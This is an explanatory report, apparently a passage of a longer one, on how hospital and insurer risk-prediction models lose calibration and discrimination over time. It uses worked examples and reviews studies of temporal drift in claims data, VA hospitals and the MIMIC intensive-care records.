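# Why Prediction Models in Hospitals and Insurers Lose Accuracy over Time

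## How hospital and insurer prediction models work, and what it means for one to lose accuracy

A clinical prediction model is a formula that turns recorded facts about a patient into an estimated chance of a later event, such as death in hospital, a bloodstream infection or an unplanned readmission. Insurers use similar formulas to estimate each member's costs for the coming year. Statisticians fit the formula to past patients whose outcomes they know, and the hospital or insurer then applies it to new patients. The estimates stay accurate only while the new patients and their records resemble those used to fit the formula.

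Such models are now common in American hospitals. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analyzed a national survey that about half of the invited hospitals answered. In 2024, 71% ran predictive models inside their electronic health record (EHR), the digital record of a patient's measurements, orders, drugs, notes and diagnoses. Hospitals most often used them to predict the course or risks of inpatients, and 80% of the hospitals with such models took at least some from the company that supplies their record software. After putting models into service, 79% evaluated or monitored at least a few, but only 58% did so for all or most.

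### From the bedside to a score

A hypothetical 74-year-old woman with long-standing heart failure arrives at a hospital with pneumonia. A nurse measures her blood pressure, a monitor tracks her oxygen level, and a doctor orders blood tests. Staff type some of the values into the EHR, and devices record others automatically. These data already describe her condition imperfectly. In *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025) point out that the choice of tests depends on the hospital's procedures as well as the patient's condition, that nurses and doctors know things they never enter, and that both typing and devices produce errors.

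Software then copies the data out of the live database into simpler tables, and a researcher turns those into a feature table. Each row represents one patient at one moment, and each column holds a feature, or model input, such as the patient's latest heart rate, their highest lactate value in the past 24 hours, or the presence of a heart failure code from an earlier stay. During development, the table also has a column for the outcome label, the recorded event that the model learns to predict. The label can differ from what happened. For example, the hospital's data may count a patient who dies at home a week after discharge as a survivor.

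Many models are logistic regressions, which combine the features like this:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here p is the predicted risk, the x's are the features, the weights b₁ to bₖ set how much each feature counts, and the intercept b₀ sets the general level of risk. If the right-hand side adds up to −0.85 for the woman with pneumonia, her predicted risk is 30%. Machine-learning models replace the sum with a more flexible function but also return one risk for each row.

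In live use, a new laboratory result or a timer triggers a request for a prediction. The software repeats the extraction and preparation on the patient's current data, runs the model, and shows the risk as an alert or a flag in the chart. Albu and colleagues describe the live extraction and preparation as an identical copy of the steps that produced the training data. Where the live steps differ from the original ones, the score changes even if the patient's condition stays the same.

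Diagnosis codes take longer to produce. *Measuring Diagnoses* (O'Malley, Cook and colleagues, 2005) traces the steps. When a patient is discharged, the physician writes a summary that lists the diagnoses in words. A professional coder reads the record and translates the words into codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). A program called a grouper sorts the codes into a payment category, and the billing department sends the claim. The physician's wording alone can change the code. Under the ICD's ninth revision, two doctors could correctly describe the same stroke as "intracerebral hemorrhage" and "cerebrovascular accident", but the first term led to code 431 and the second to code 436.

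The woman's claim reaches her insurer, where it joins the bills from her cardiologist and her pharmacy. The insurer's feature table has one row per member and a column for each group of diagnoses that appeared during the year. The model usually produces an expected cost instead of an alert. In risk adjustment, that figure sets a payment. Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, pays a private insurer more for a member whose recorded diagnoses predict higher costs. If no provider bills for her heart failure during the year, the model rates her as healthier and less expensive than she is.

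### Records and bills compared

Claims data are the bills that providers send to insurers, with codes for diagnoses, procedures and drugs. They cover care wherever it took place, while an EHR covers one hospital system in much greater detail. *Assessing the quality of electronic health record data* (Lee, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for the same patients, about 12,900 a year, all aged 65 or over with type 2 diabetes, using University of Florida health system records and Medicare claims from 2013 to 2020. The EHR held 38% of the visits and admissions that appeared in the claims, and 68% of the deaths. An outcome label based on deaths in the EHR would therefore have missed nearly a third of the deaths in this group. The claims contained no laboratory values or body mass index, so they could show that a patient had a blood sugar test but not the result.

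The gap between the two sources also changed. Among patients whose claims listed heart failure, the share with the diagnosis in the EHR rose from 29% in 2013 to 54% in 2020. A model that used the EHR diagnosis would have received different inputs over those years even if the patients had been just as ill.

Insurance claims leave out clinical measurements, which limits the models built from them. Medicare builds its readmission models from claims, although the lack of test results and disease severity could strongly affect their accuracy, according to *A Framework for Modeling and Interpreting Patient Subgroups Applied to Hospital Readmission* (2022). The claims-based models in *Predicting Atrial Fibrillation Ablation Outcomes* (2025), which concern a procedure for an irregular heartbeat, lacked basic measurements such as the heart's pumping strength. They did not perform well enough to guide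 decisions about individual patients, and the paper proposes using them to monitor quality across whole health systems.

The sources also differ in how soon their data become available. A laboratory result can reach an EHR model within the hour, but the codes for the current stay do not yet exist when the model runs, so a live model can use only codes from earlier stays. Claims come later still, since American providers have up to a year to send a Medicare bill. For services in July 2023, the Chronic Conditions Warehouse's *Original Medicare Claims and Part D Events Maturity* (2026) reports that about 44% of inpatient claims had arrived by the end of the month and 96% two months later, but it took four months for 95% to reach their final form. Among the inpatient claims that arrived in the month of service, 5.2% later had a different payment and 1.1% a different primary diagnosis. Some databases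 add further delay. In Colorado's statewide claims database, commercial and Medicaid claims run about two months behind and Medicare claims about a year, according to CIVHC's *Medicare Data in the CO APCD* (2025). A hospital can therefore compare predicted with actual inpatient deaths within weeks, while an insurer that predicts next year's costs has to wait for the year to end and the claims to become final.

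### Four measures of accuracy

The definitions in this section all use the example of an invented hospital with 1,000 patients. Its model gives 800 of them a 5% risk of death and the other 200 a 30% risk, and both figures match the actual death rates. The model therefore predicts 40 + 60 = 100 deaths, and 100 patients die. Staff receive an alert for every patient with a predicted risk of 25% or more, so they receive one for each of the 200 high-risk patients.

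Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients by risk. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random patient with the outcome scores above a random patient without it, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. In the invented hospital, 60 of the 100 patients who died were in the high-risk group, and 760 of the 900 survivors were in the low-risk group. A random patient who died therefore outranks a random survivor with probability 0.60 × 0.844 = 0.507. The two tie with probability 0.431, and adding half of that, 0.216, to 0.507 gives an AUROC of 0.72.

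Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 of every 100 patients given a 20% risk have the outcome. The simplest check compares the average predicted risk with the overall observed rate. A more detailed check is the calibration slope, which *Perioperative risk scores* (Bedford, Redfern and colleagues, 2024) explains as a test of the spread of predictions. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, for example a risk near 100% for patients of whom 75% have the event, while a slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough.

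The Brier score is the average squared difference between each patient's predicted risk and the actual outcome, with death counted as 1 and survival as 0. Lower scores are better. The score reflects both discrimination and calibration, and it also depends on how common the outcome is. The invented model scores 0.080, compared with 0.090 for assigning all 1,000 patients the average risk of 10%.

Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who go on to have the outcome. Here it is 60 out of 200, or 30%.

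A better treatment then cuts every patient's risk of death by 30%, but the model stays the same. The low-risk patients now die at a rate of 3.5% and the high-risk patients at 21%, for a total of 28 + 42 = 70 deaths.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths the model predicts | 100 | 100 |
| Deaths that occur | 100 | 70 |
| AUROC | 0.722 | 0.715 |
| Brier score of the model | 0.080 | 0.062 |
| Brier score of giving everyone the average risk | 0.090 | 0.065 |
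| Deaths among flagged patients | 30% | 21% |

The AUROC hardly changes, because the high-risk group still accounts for 60% of deaths. The Brier score improves, because deaths have become rarer and squared errors tend to be smaller when events are rare. A quality team that watched only these two measures would see no sign of a problem. But the model's advantage in Brier score over a forecast that gives every patient the average risk has shrunk from 0.010 to 0.003, and the model now predicts 100 deaths where 70 occur. The flagged patients have a true risk of 21%, below the hospital's 25% threshold, so the hospital should flag none of them.

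Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues conclude in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) that calibration is typically more vulnerable than discrimination to differences in place and time. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* (2023) reports a similar pattern in simulations. When the event rate fell or rose steadily, a model that was never updated still ranked patients as well as the updated ones, and its calibration slope stayed within 0.02 of 1, but the overall level of its predicted risks moved further from the true level at every step.

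### Three kinds of shift

X stands for a patient's features and Y for the outcome label. P(X) is the mix of feature values among the patients, and P(Y) is the overall outcome rate. A prediction model estimates P(Y|X), the outcome rate among patients with given features. A temporal shift is any change over time in the joint distribution P(X, Y), which is how often each combination of features and outcome occurs. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) classifies these shifts by which distributions change and which stay the same.

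In covariate shift, the distribution of patient characteristics, P(X), changes, while the probability of the outcome given those characteristics, P(Y|X), stays the same. For example, a hospital may use a model on younger patients that developers trained on elderly ones, with the same diagnostic logic. If the model had the risks right at every age, it stays calibrated. Its AUROC can still fall if the new patients are more alike, because similar patients are harder to rank by risk. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of 104 cardiovascular models on new data, in which the median AUROC dropped from 0.76 to 0.64. About a third of that drop came from more uniform patients. A lower AUROC alone is therefore weak evidence that a model's weights are no longer correct.

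Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y), the features typical of each outcome, stays fixed. The standard example is an outbreak, in which sick patients have the same typical features as before but there are more of them. By Bayes' rule, the odds of disease rise by the same factor for every patient, so the old model underpredicts everyone's risk. If the share of patients with the disease rises from 10% to 20%, the odds rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25, and a patient whose features used to indicate a 20% risk now has a 36% risk.

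In concept shift, P(Y|X) itself changes, so patients with the same recorded features have a different outcome rate than before. Guan and colleagues give the example of a new guideline that assigns a different diagnosis to the same findings. The better treatment in the invented hospital is another example, because patients' risks fell while the mix of patients stayed the same. Because X contains only what someone recorded, a change in recording can also shift P(Y|X) with no change in the disease.

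In real data, several kinds of change usually occur together. Even the invented treatment lowers P(Y), from 10% to 7%, as well as P(Y|X). *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* (Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a register of 25,344 admissions to 34 Polish intensive care units between 2010 and 2020, in which all three quantities changed. Between the first and last fifths of admissions, the share of patients with recorded high blood pressure rose from 37.5% to 61.1%, and deaths fell from 44.2% to 40.5%. Patients with recorded high blood pressure had lower odds of death than the others at the start (an odds ratio of 0.85) but higher odds in the next period. Liberski and colleagues find it implausible that the condition's effect on the body reversed within a decade. They think it likelier that the early entries marked a selected, better-managed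 group, and that the entry no longer distinguished this group once most patients had it.

### Speed and shape of the loss

Changes can happen overnight or over years. Guan and colleagues note that an abrupt change can cause a sharp drop in performance, which staff may treat as an anomaly, while a slow decline can go unnoticed unless someone monitors the model. Fernández-Narro (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, describes a way to distinguish abrupt from gradual changes using only the data. The method compares the distribution of records in each year with that in every other year, then plots the years as points, with similar years close together. A gradual trend appears as a continuous path and an abrupt change as a gap between clusters. In records from a Boston hospital for 2008 to 2019, the gap coincided with the switch to a new edition of the ICD.

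Accuracy loss can also take the form of level drift or structural drift. In level drift, all predicted risks are too high or too low by a common factor because the intercept b₀ in the logistic formula is out of date. In structural drift, the weights b₁ to bₖ of individual features are wrong. Liberski and colleagues distinguish the two by fitting a model on earlier admissions, applying it to the next period, and calculating the calibration slope and intercept. A slope near 1 with an intercept away from 0 suggests level drift. In their last period, the model predicted that 44.4% of patients would die, and 40.5% did. The slopes across all periods were between 0.99 and 1.19, so the weights had stayed largely accurate. Their evidence is limited because the number of units contributing patients fell from 29 to 15 during the study, which changed the mix of hospitals.

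The invented hospital shows almost pure level drift, with a slope of 0.95. Suppose instead that the new treatment helps only the 200 high-risk patients, cutting their risk from 30% to 10%. Deaths fall to 40 + 20 = 60, and the AUROC falls to 0.57. Multiplying every prediction by 0.6 would correct the total but give the two groups predicted risks of 3% and 18%, when their true risks are 5% and 10%. Level drift can be repaired by recalibration, which corrects an existing model's predicted risks, often with a single number. Structural drift takes more work because it calls for refitting, in which statisticians estimate the model's weights again on new data.

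These losses have several causes. When hospitals replace or reconfigure their record software, data about the same care for the same patients reaches the model in a different form, which is called an infrastructure shift. When health authorities revise diagnosis codes, they contribute to coding drift, in which providers record different codes for the same condition. Payment rules that reward fuller recording raise coding intensity, the number and severity of diagnoses that providers record for patients of equal health. New treatments lower the risk for patients with a given set of features, as do staff who act on the model's alerts. Doctors also change which tests they order, patients change where they seek care, and hospitals change how they record outcomes, so the meaning of a feature or outcome label can change even if its name doesn't.

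## How much accuracy models lose over the years

### What to compare an old model with

A hospital that checks its model once a year usually compares this year's AUROC with last year's. A drop may mean that the model is out of date, or only that this year's patients are harder to rank by risk. The comparison can't show which, because the model's age and the patients both change from year to year. A fairer test compares the old model with one newly fitted on current data, using the same patients for both.

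Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023), in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, turned this test into a definition. They count an outcome as shifted between last year and this year if

φₜ(fₜ) − φₜ(fₜ₋₁) > 0

Here fₜ₋₁ is the model fitted on last year's data, fₜ is the model fitted on this year's, and φₜ is a measure of accuracy on this year's patients, for which Ji and colleagues use the AUROC. The year-on-year check instead computes φₜ₋₁(fₜ₋₁) − φₜ(fₜ₋₁), which is the old model's AUROC last year minus its AUROC this year. The refitting definition is narrower than temporal shift in general because it excludes the many changes in the data that leave the old model as good as a new one.

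One of their outcomes, a first diagnosis of headache, shows how the two calculations fit together. The model fitted on 2019 data had an AUROC of 0.638 on 2019 patients and 0.616 on 2020 patients, a fall of 0.022. A model fitted on 2020 data reached 0.634 on the 2020 patients. So about 0.018 of the fall came from using an outdated model, and the remaining 0.004 came from the diagnosis being harder to predict in 2020.

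An old model can also fall behind a retrained one while its own score rises. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* follows a model that uses emergency triage data to predict which patients will need a hospital bed. Its AUROC was 0.860 on the 2016 and 2017 records used to train it and averaged 0.875 from 2018 to 2023. But a version retrained every six months averaged 0.893 over the same period, and the old model's average daily error in predicted beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42.

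The refitted model is an imperfect benchmark, because one year of data may be too little to fit a good model. In *Tracking Adaptation Time*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) divide the old model's accuracy by the refitted model's and cap the ratio at 1 for cases where the old model is more accurate. They tested this measure on school portraits and satellite images, so how it behaves on health records is unknown.

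### A scan of 242 outcomes in insurance claims

Ji and colleagues applied their definition to data from Independence Blue Cross, an insurer whose members live mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The records covered more than 1.6 million people from 2014 to mid-2021. The 242 outcomes were 100 first diagnoses, 100 abnormal laboratory results, which the insurer receives from laboratories under contract with it, and 42 groups of procedures. For each member and month, a logistic regression used more than 15,000 features from the previous 30 days to predict whether a given outcome would occur in the next three months.

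Each task is one outcome in one year. For the 142 test and procedure outcomes, the scan compared each year from 2016 to 2020 with the year before. Comparisons for the 100 first-diagnosis outcomes began in 2018, because ruling out earlier diagnoses requires a longer history. The total is 142 × 5 + 100 × 3 = 1,010 tasks.

Ji and colleagues tested a task only if at least 25 patients in the validation data had the outcome in each of the two years and both models ranked patients better than chance. The new model also had to beat the old one on the validation data, with a 90% confidence interval for the difference entirely above zero. For tasks that met these conditions, they ran a permutation test on the held-out test data. They randomly chose, for each patient, whether to swap the two models' rankings of all that patient's records. If the models are equally good, swapping should make no difference,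 so the p-value is roughly the share of 2,000 such shuffles that give a larger AUROC gap than the real one. They swapped each patient's records together because the average member contributes 34 monthly records, which resemble each other. Finally, they held the expected share of false discoveries to 5% and kept only tasks with an AUROC gap above 0.01.

In the end 98 tasks, or 9.7%, qualified. They fall very unevenly across years and types of outcome:

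| Type of outcome | Shifted tasks before 2020 | Shifted tasks in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnoses | 2 of 200 | 33 of 100 |
| Procedures | 2 of 168 | 10 of 42 |
| Abnormal test results | 32 of 400 | 19 of 100 |
| All | 36 of 768 (4.7%) | 62 of 242 (25.6%) |

Before the pandemic, a one-year-old model was clearly worse than a new one for about one outcome in twenty. Most of those outcomes were test results, some of them affected by a change in how laboratories recorded kidney function. In 2020, the one-year-old model was clearly worse for one outcome in four.

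These shares are probably too low for models that stay in use longer. A model whose AUROC falls by 0.008 every year stays under the 0.01 threshold in each one-year comparison but has lost 0.04 after five years. Some of the models also had little ranking ability to lose, with an average AUROC of about 0.67 for the five most common diagnoses. The AUROC barely changes with level drift, so the scan gives no estimate of how many models had come to predict too much or too little risk.

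Ji and colleagues ran the simpler year-on-year check on the same tasks. It flagged 72, of which only 37 met the refitting definition, and it missed 61 others that did. For example, it flagged slow blood clotting in 2018 because the 2017 model scored lower than it had the year before, but a model fitted on 2018 data did no better. It missed colonoscopy in 2020 because the old model's AUROC rose, even though the new model's was much higher.

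The 35 are errors only when deciding whether to refit the model. Doctors who use a clotting model do get a worse ranking in the harder year, whatever the reason. The year-on-year check also needs less current data because it doesn't require training a second model, although both methods have to wait three months for the outcomes.

### How to read the figure of 93.0%

The scan also looked for groups of patients for whom the old model had become worse, and found at least one in 93.0% of tasks. That number depends heavily on how the search works. The program marks each record in the current year for which the old model's error is larger than the new model's. With the error measure that Ji and colleagues chose, these are the records for which the new model's prediction is closer to what happened. A decision tree then learns to predict the marks from the patient's features and the outcome. The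 records that the tree picks out form the subgroup, and the researchers test the AUROC gap inside it.

The use of the outcome makes the test much easier to pass. An invented example with four patients and two equally good models shows why:

| Patient | Had the outcome | Old model's risk | New model's risk | Closer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 30% | 50% | New |
| B | Yes | 50% | 30% | Old |
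| C | No | 40% | 20% | New |
| D | No | 20% | 40% | Old |

Neither model is out of date, and both have an AUROC of 0.75 because each ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly. But in the subgroup of A and C, the new model's AUROC is 1 and the old model's is 0, and in the subgroup of B and D these values are reversed.

The same holds for any two models. Among the records where the new model's prediction is closer to the outcome, it gives higher risks than the old one to people with the outcome and lower risks to people without it, so it ranks them at least as well. Testing on held-out patients does not remove this advantage, because the tree also uses their outcomes to sort them. A real tree reproduces the marks imperfectly, which weakens the effect but does not reverse it.

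The number of affected subgroups found also depended on the type of subgroup model. In a test of 15 tasks covering the five most common diagnoses, Ji and colleagues found 14 affected subgroups with decision trees and none with logistic regressions or random forests, so they chose decision trees.

For one outcome, Ji and colleagues found evidence that chance alone did not produce all the disagreement between models from adjacent years. Two models fitted on different samples from the same year showed smaller differences in error. A stronger check would repeat the whole search with same-year pairs for every outcome and count how many subgroups it flags. Until someone does that, the 93.0% is weak evidence about the effect of time. It is also weak evidence about patients whom a hospital could identify in advance, because some of the subgroups may be definable only after the outcome is known. Ji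 and colleagues give the example of people aged 45 to 50 who are diagnosed with cancer.

### Long follow-up in hospitals

Researchers can measure a loss of calibration without a refitted model for comparison. Any gap between predicted and observed deaths is a loss, because someone could always have predicted the right number, however hard the year.

Two studies led by Sharon Davis of Vanderbilt University measured this gap with national records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for veterans. In the study of acute kidney injury that began in hospital, the team fitted models on admissions from 2003 and tested them up to 2012. According to a summary by Van Calster and colleagues, the AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75, but the models increasingly overpredicted risk. Over that period, the share of patients with the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. If nothing else had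 changed, a model that still predicted an average risk of 7.7% in 2012 would have overestimated it by about a quarter. Later patients were also older, and more of them had a history of cancer or diabetes.

*Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality* (2018) reports on models that predict death within 30 days, fitted with seven methods on admissions from 2006 and tested on admissions from 2007 to 2013. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* brings the two studies together. All the methods kept their discrimination but lost calibration, and overprediction grew as the events became rarer. Random forests, which average many decision trees, and neural networks lost less calibration than the regressions did, except that for deaths, a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights kept its calibration about as well as the random forest.

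The gap between predicted and actual risk can become very large. Van Calster and colleagues also describe EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, which researchers tested on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. At the start of that period, it predicted an average risk of 5.6%, while 4.1% of patients died. At the end, it predicted 7.6%, while 2.8% died. The ratio of predicted to observed deaths rose from 1.4 to 2.7 because patients' recorded features indicated more risk over time while the actual risk fell.

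Discrimination fell clearly in one hospital study that compared old models with refitted ones. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks on intensive-care records from a Boston hospital for 2008 to 2010. The networks made four predictions four hours after admission: death within a week, a stay of more than three further days, the start of mechanical ventilation, and sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The study then compared them with networks trained on each later group of years. The largest gap was for sepsis, where the old model's AUROC on 2017–2019 patients was 0.090 lower than that of the model trained on those years (95% confidence interval 0.080 to 0.101). The old long-stay model also did worse than its newer counterparts, while the models for death and ventilation changed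 much less.

Guo and colleagues expressed the sepsis model's loss of accuracy as errors among 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, with an alert threshold of 10% risk. The old model misses 5 of the 11 and raises 32 false alarms. A model trained on data from 2017–2019 misses 4 and raises 23 false alarms. Their data give dates only in three-year groups, so they could not tell whether accuracy fell steadily or all at once.

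Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) reported more favorable results in a later study, *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*. They built models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals, a community hospital and a heart and diabetes center. They trained the models on data up to 2017 at the community hospital and up to 2018 at the heart center, then tested them on every following year through 2021. None of the six models showed a significant change in AUROC between any two years. At the community hospital, the AUROC for kidney injury was 0.905 in 2018 and 0.907 in 2021. Calibration changed for delirium and sepsis at the community hospital, and slightly for sepsis at the heart center.

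To judge whether the calibration changes mattered, the team calculated net benefit, which is the number of correct alerts minus a weighted number of false ones, divided by the number of patients. The weight is the odds of the alert threshold, so false alarms count for less when the threshold is low. Net benefit did not differ significantly between years for any model, even though the share of stays with a sepsis alert at the community hospital rose from 11.9% to 17.2% while the share with sepsis stayed at 1.7%. At the sepsis threshold of 2.67%, a false alarm counts for only 0.027 of a correct alert, so five more false alarms per 100 patients lower net benefit about as much as one more missed case per 700 patients. Nurses who answer the alerts may weigh false alarms differently.

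The German result is also limited evidence of stability. The researchers had no refitted models to compare with, so they could not tell whether a newer model would have done better. They scored each prediction at the end of the stay, when the record is fullest, and followed the models for at most four years.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) ran the largest recent follow-up, *Emerging algorithmic bias*, which covers 1.74 million operations at VA hospitals. They trained random forests on 2013 data to predict death, pneumonia and unplanned readmission within 30 days of surgery, and tested them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. Calibration worsened for all three models, as did accuracy, measured as the share of patients a model put on the correct side of a fixed threshold. The readmission model's performance changed most, as the readmission rate fell from 9.3%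 to 7.3%. A monitor automatically recalibrated a model whenever its errors grew, which happened twice for death, four times for pneumonia and six times for readmission. All three models were first recalibrated in 2014, within a year of the training data.

This study also offers firmer evidence on subgroups, because Davis and colleagues chose the groups in advance. The accuracy gap between women and men widened for all three original models. The pneumonia model lost more accuracy for Black patients than for White patients. The readmission model became less accurate overall, but its racial gap stayed stable.

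Researchers in Hong Kong trained a separate model on each year of data from 2008 to 2017 and tested them all on patients from 2018. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* reports an AUROC of 0.852 for the model trained on 2008 data and 0.878 for the one trained on 2017 data, a difference of 0.027 before rounding. The model trained on 2013 data scored highest, at 0.881, so differences of a few thousandths probably mean little here.

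*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) reports much faster losses. Its models were trained on records from the Mass General Brigham health system and tested on patients at Duke. Losses were measured against a "newborn" model, which was trained and tested on data from the same calendar year. A model trained on only one year of data lost 11.5% of its performance after two years. Methods that also used other data lost less over that time, but one of them went from a 5.7% loss after two years to 24.8% after eight. A small loss can simply mean that a model was never very accurate. Another method lost only 1.8% in eight years but had the lowest worst-case AUROC of those tested, 0.731.

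Outside hospitals, too, a model can keep ranking people nearly as well while its predicted risks become less accurate. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* tests a model of severe tooth loss on a national US health survey. From 2016 to 2024, its AUROC fell from 0.864 to 0.850, while observed cases fell from 101% to 79% of the predicted number.

*Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections* reports the steepest fall in the recent literature, from an AUROC of 0.924 on data from 2020 to 2023 to 0.586 in 2024. Of the reported falls, this one deserves the least weight, because the 2024 test had only 60 cases and the interval around 0.586 runs from 0.468 to 0.695. The share of infections that resisted all tested drugs also halved, from 75.7% to 37.6%. A change only in how common resistance is (pure label shift) cannot explain the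 fall, because it leaves the AUROC unchanged. Either the typical features of resistant infections changed, or the starting figure was too high.

The accuracy reported for a model before it goes into use is often too high, and in those cases part of the apparent loss afterward is a correction of the original estimate. In *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) simulated yearly or monthly deployment on six medical data sources and found that the usual evaluation method overstates later accuracy in several of them. That method tests a model on patients picked at random from all years, so the model has also learned from the years in which it is tested. None of the 23 papers at a 2022 conference on machine learning for health took time into account in its evaluation.

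### Why the figures disagree

Part of the spread comes from which outcome a model predicts. Guo and colleagues used the same hospital, features and type of network for all four tasks, and still found a large loss for sepsis and little for death. How hospitals define an outcome label may matter as much as the disease. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues identified sepsis and delirium from discharge codes and kidney injury from laboratory criteria, and only the kidney models stayed calibrated at both hospitals. They suggest that changes in coding policy explain the difference but did not test this. Reducing the number of patients or the rate of kidney injury in their data did not reproduce the loss of calibration.

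Some features stay useful longer than others. For the headache outcome, Ji and colleagues narrowed the gap between the old and new models from 0.018 to 0.014 by recording whether each event had occurred in the past 365 days instead of the past 30. But changes in individual features don't necessarily harm the whole model. In the Polish intensive-care register, Liberski and colleagues found that the adjusted associations of 15 of 37 features with death differed significantly between periods, yet a fixed model still ranked patients well. They attribute this to the changes partly cancelling out.

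The type of model seems to matter less than the older VA studies implied. Random forests lost less calibration than regressions in those studies, but all three random forests that Davis and colleagues followed from 2013 lost calibration.

A model's age alone is a poor predictor of how much accuracy it has lost. The Hong Kong model from 2013 outperformed four newer ones on 2018 patients. A single disruption can reduce accuracy more than several uneventful years, and the emergency admission model deteriorated mostly between 2020 and 2022.

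Estimates of accuracy loss vary most with the choice of measure. At the German community hospital, the sepsis model looks stable by AUROC and net benefit, but its calibration has shifted and it sends 45% more alerts.

### Do most clinical models decay within a few years?

Hospitals often assume that their models will lose accuracy over time. *Risk-Adjusting Mortality in the Nationwide Veterans Affairs Healthcare System* describes a model for inpatient deaths that the VA recalibrates every year, and presents periodic refitting as necessary to keep performance from degrading.

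The evidence suggests that models usually don't get much worse at ranking patients as they age. In the claims scan, fewer than 5% of one-year-old models were clearly behind before 2020, and for first diagnoses it was 1%. The VA models for kidney injury and death kept their discrimination for seven to nine years, and the Hong Kong mortality model lost less than 0.03 of AUROC in ten. The Boston sepsis model and the model trained on a single year at Mass General Brigham had large losses, but nothing suggests that such losses are typical.

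The evidence that models decay is much stronger if decay means wrong risk levels. Calibration worsened for every method in the two older VA studies, for all three surgical models, for EuroSCORE and for the tooth-loss model, but the German kidney models stayed calibrated. In several of the clearest cases the outcome was becoming rarer, which pushes any fixed model toward overprediction. There is less reason to expect the same loss when the outcome's rate is steady.

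Nobody can yet say reliably what share of models lose accuracy. Three of the long follow-up studies come from the same VA system, and researchers choose which models to study. The only systematic count, the claims scan, covers one insurer and looks one year ahead. It also measures ranking, the kind of accuracy that holds up best.

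## Changes in record systems and data feeds

The term "infrastructure change" covers two different problems. The first occurs when a hospital replaces its record software and the columns a model uses change their names, units or meaning, which makes a model that used to work less accurate. The second is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use. Developers train the model on an archive, a database of records that staff have completed and corrected, but the hospital runs it on a live feed, where entries arrive late and some are missing or still wrong. This difference lowers accuracy from the first day of use, and a hospital can mistake it for aging if it compares live results with the developers' earlier tests.

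### A new record system in Boston

In 2008 the intensive care units at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston switched from a record system called CareVue to one called MetaVision. Both systems file each measurement under an item number, but the numbers differ. Heart rate is item 211 in CareVue and item 220045 in MetaVision. After the switch, a model that read heart rate from item 211 received no values, although nurses measured heart rates as before.

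Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, used this switch to test how well models keep their accuracy over time. The hospital's intensive care records from 2001 to 2012 are public in the MIMIC-III database, but the true dates are hidden to protect patients. Most researchers therefore mix all the years together for training and testing. Nestor and colleagues obtained the year of each stay under a restricted agreement. They took 21,877 patients' first stays of at least 36 hours and used the first 24 hours of data to predict death in intensive care (7.4% of patients) and a stay of more than three days (47.1%).

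The inputs were 181 laboratory results and vital signs, hour by hour, plus a few demographic facts. For each item and hour, the model received the latest value, a marker for whether staff had measured it in that hour, and the time since the last measurement. An empty heart rate column therefore removes the value and also makes it look as if nobody has checked the patient's heart rate, which in ordinary records can be a sign that staff consider the patient stable.

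The researchers tried three training schedules: 2001–2002 only, the previous year only, and all earlier years. The table covers the third schedule, in which models are retrained every year on all the data available. It shows the largest fall in AUROC for predicting death between 2003, the first test year, and any later year.

| Model | 181 raw items | 68 clinical concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
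| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (neural network for sequences) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (neural network for sequences with gaps) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Accuracy fell sharply in 2008 for models that used raw items. Retraining the models every year did not prevent the fall, because the training data were still mostly CareVue records, in which the MetaVision columns were empty. Only GRU-D began to recover, after about two years of new records.

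For the right-hand column, Nestor and colleagues manually grouped items that measure the same thing into one clinical concept, converted them to a common unit and averaged them. Items 211 and 220045 both fill a single heart rate column, and white blood cell count combines three CareVue items with one from MetaVision. The 181 items became 68 concepts, and the random forest's largest fall shrank from 0.29 to 0.06, or from 0.10 to 0.03 for long stays.

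Because the patients and years are the same in both columns, most of the random forest's drop must come from how the software filed the measurements. The remaining 0.06 may include real changes in patients and care. Some of the benefit of grouping items into concepts is unrelated to time. When Nestor and colleagues mixed the years at random, the random forest scored 0.82 on raw items and 0.86 on concepts. The mixed test also overstated how well the raw-item model would do on future years, where it averaged 0.76.

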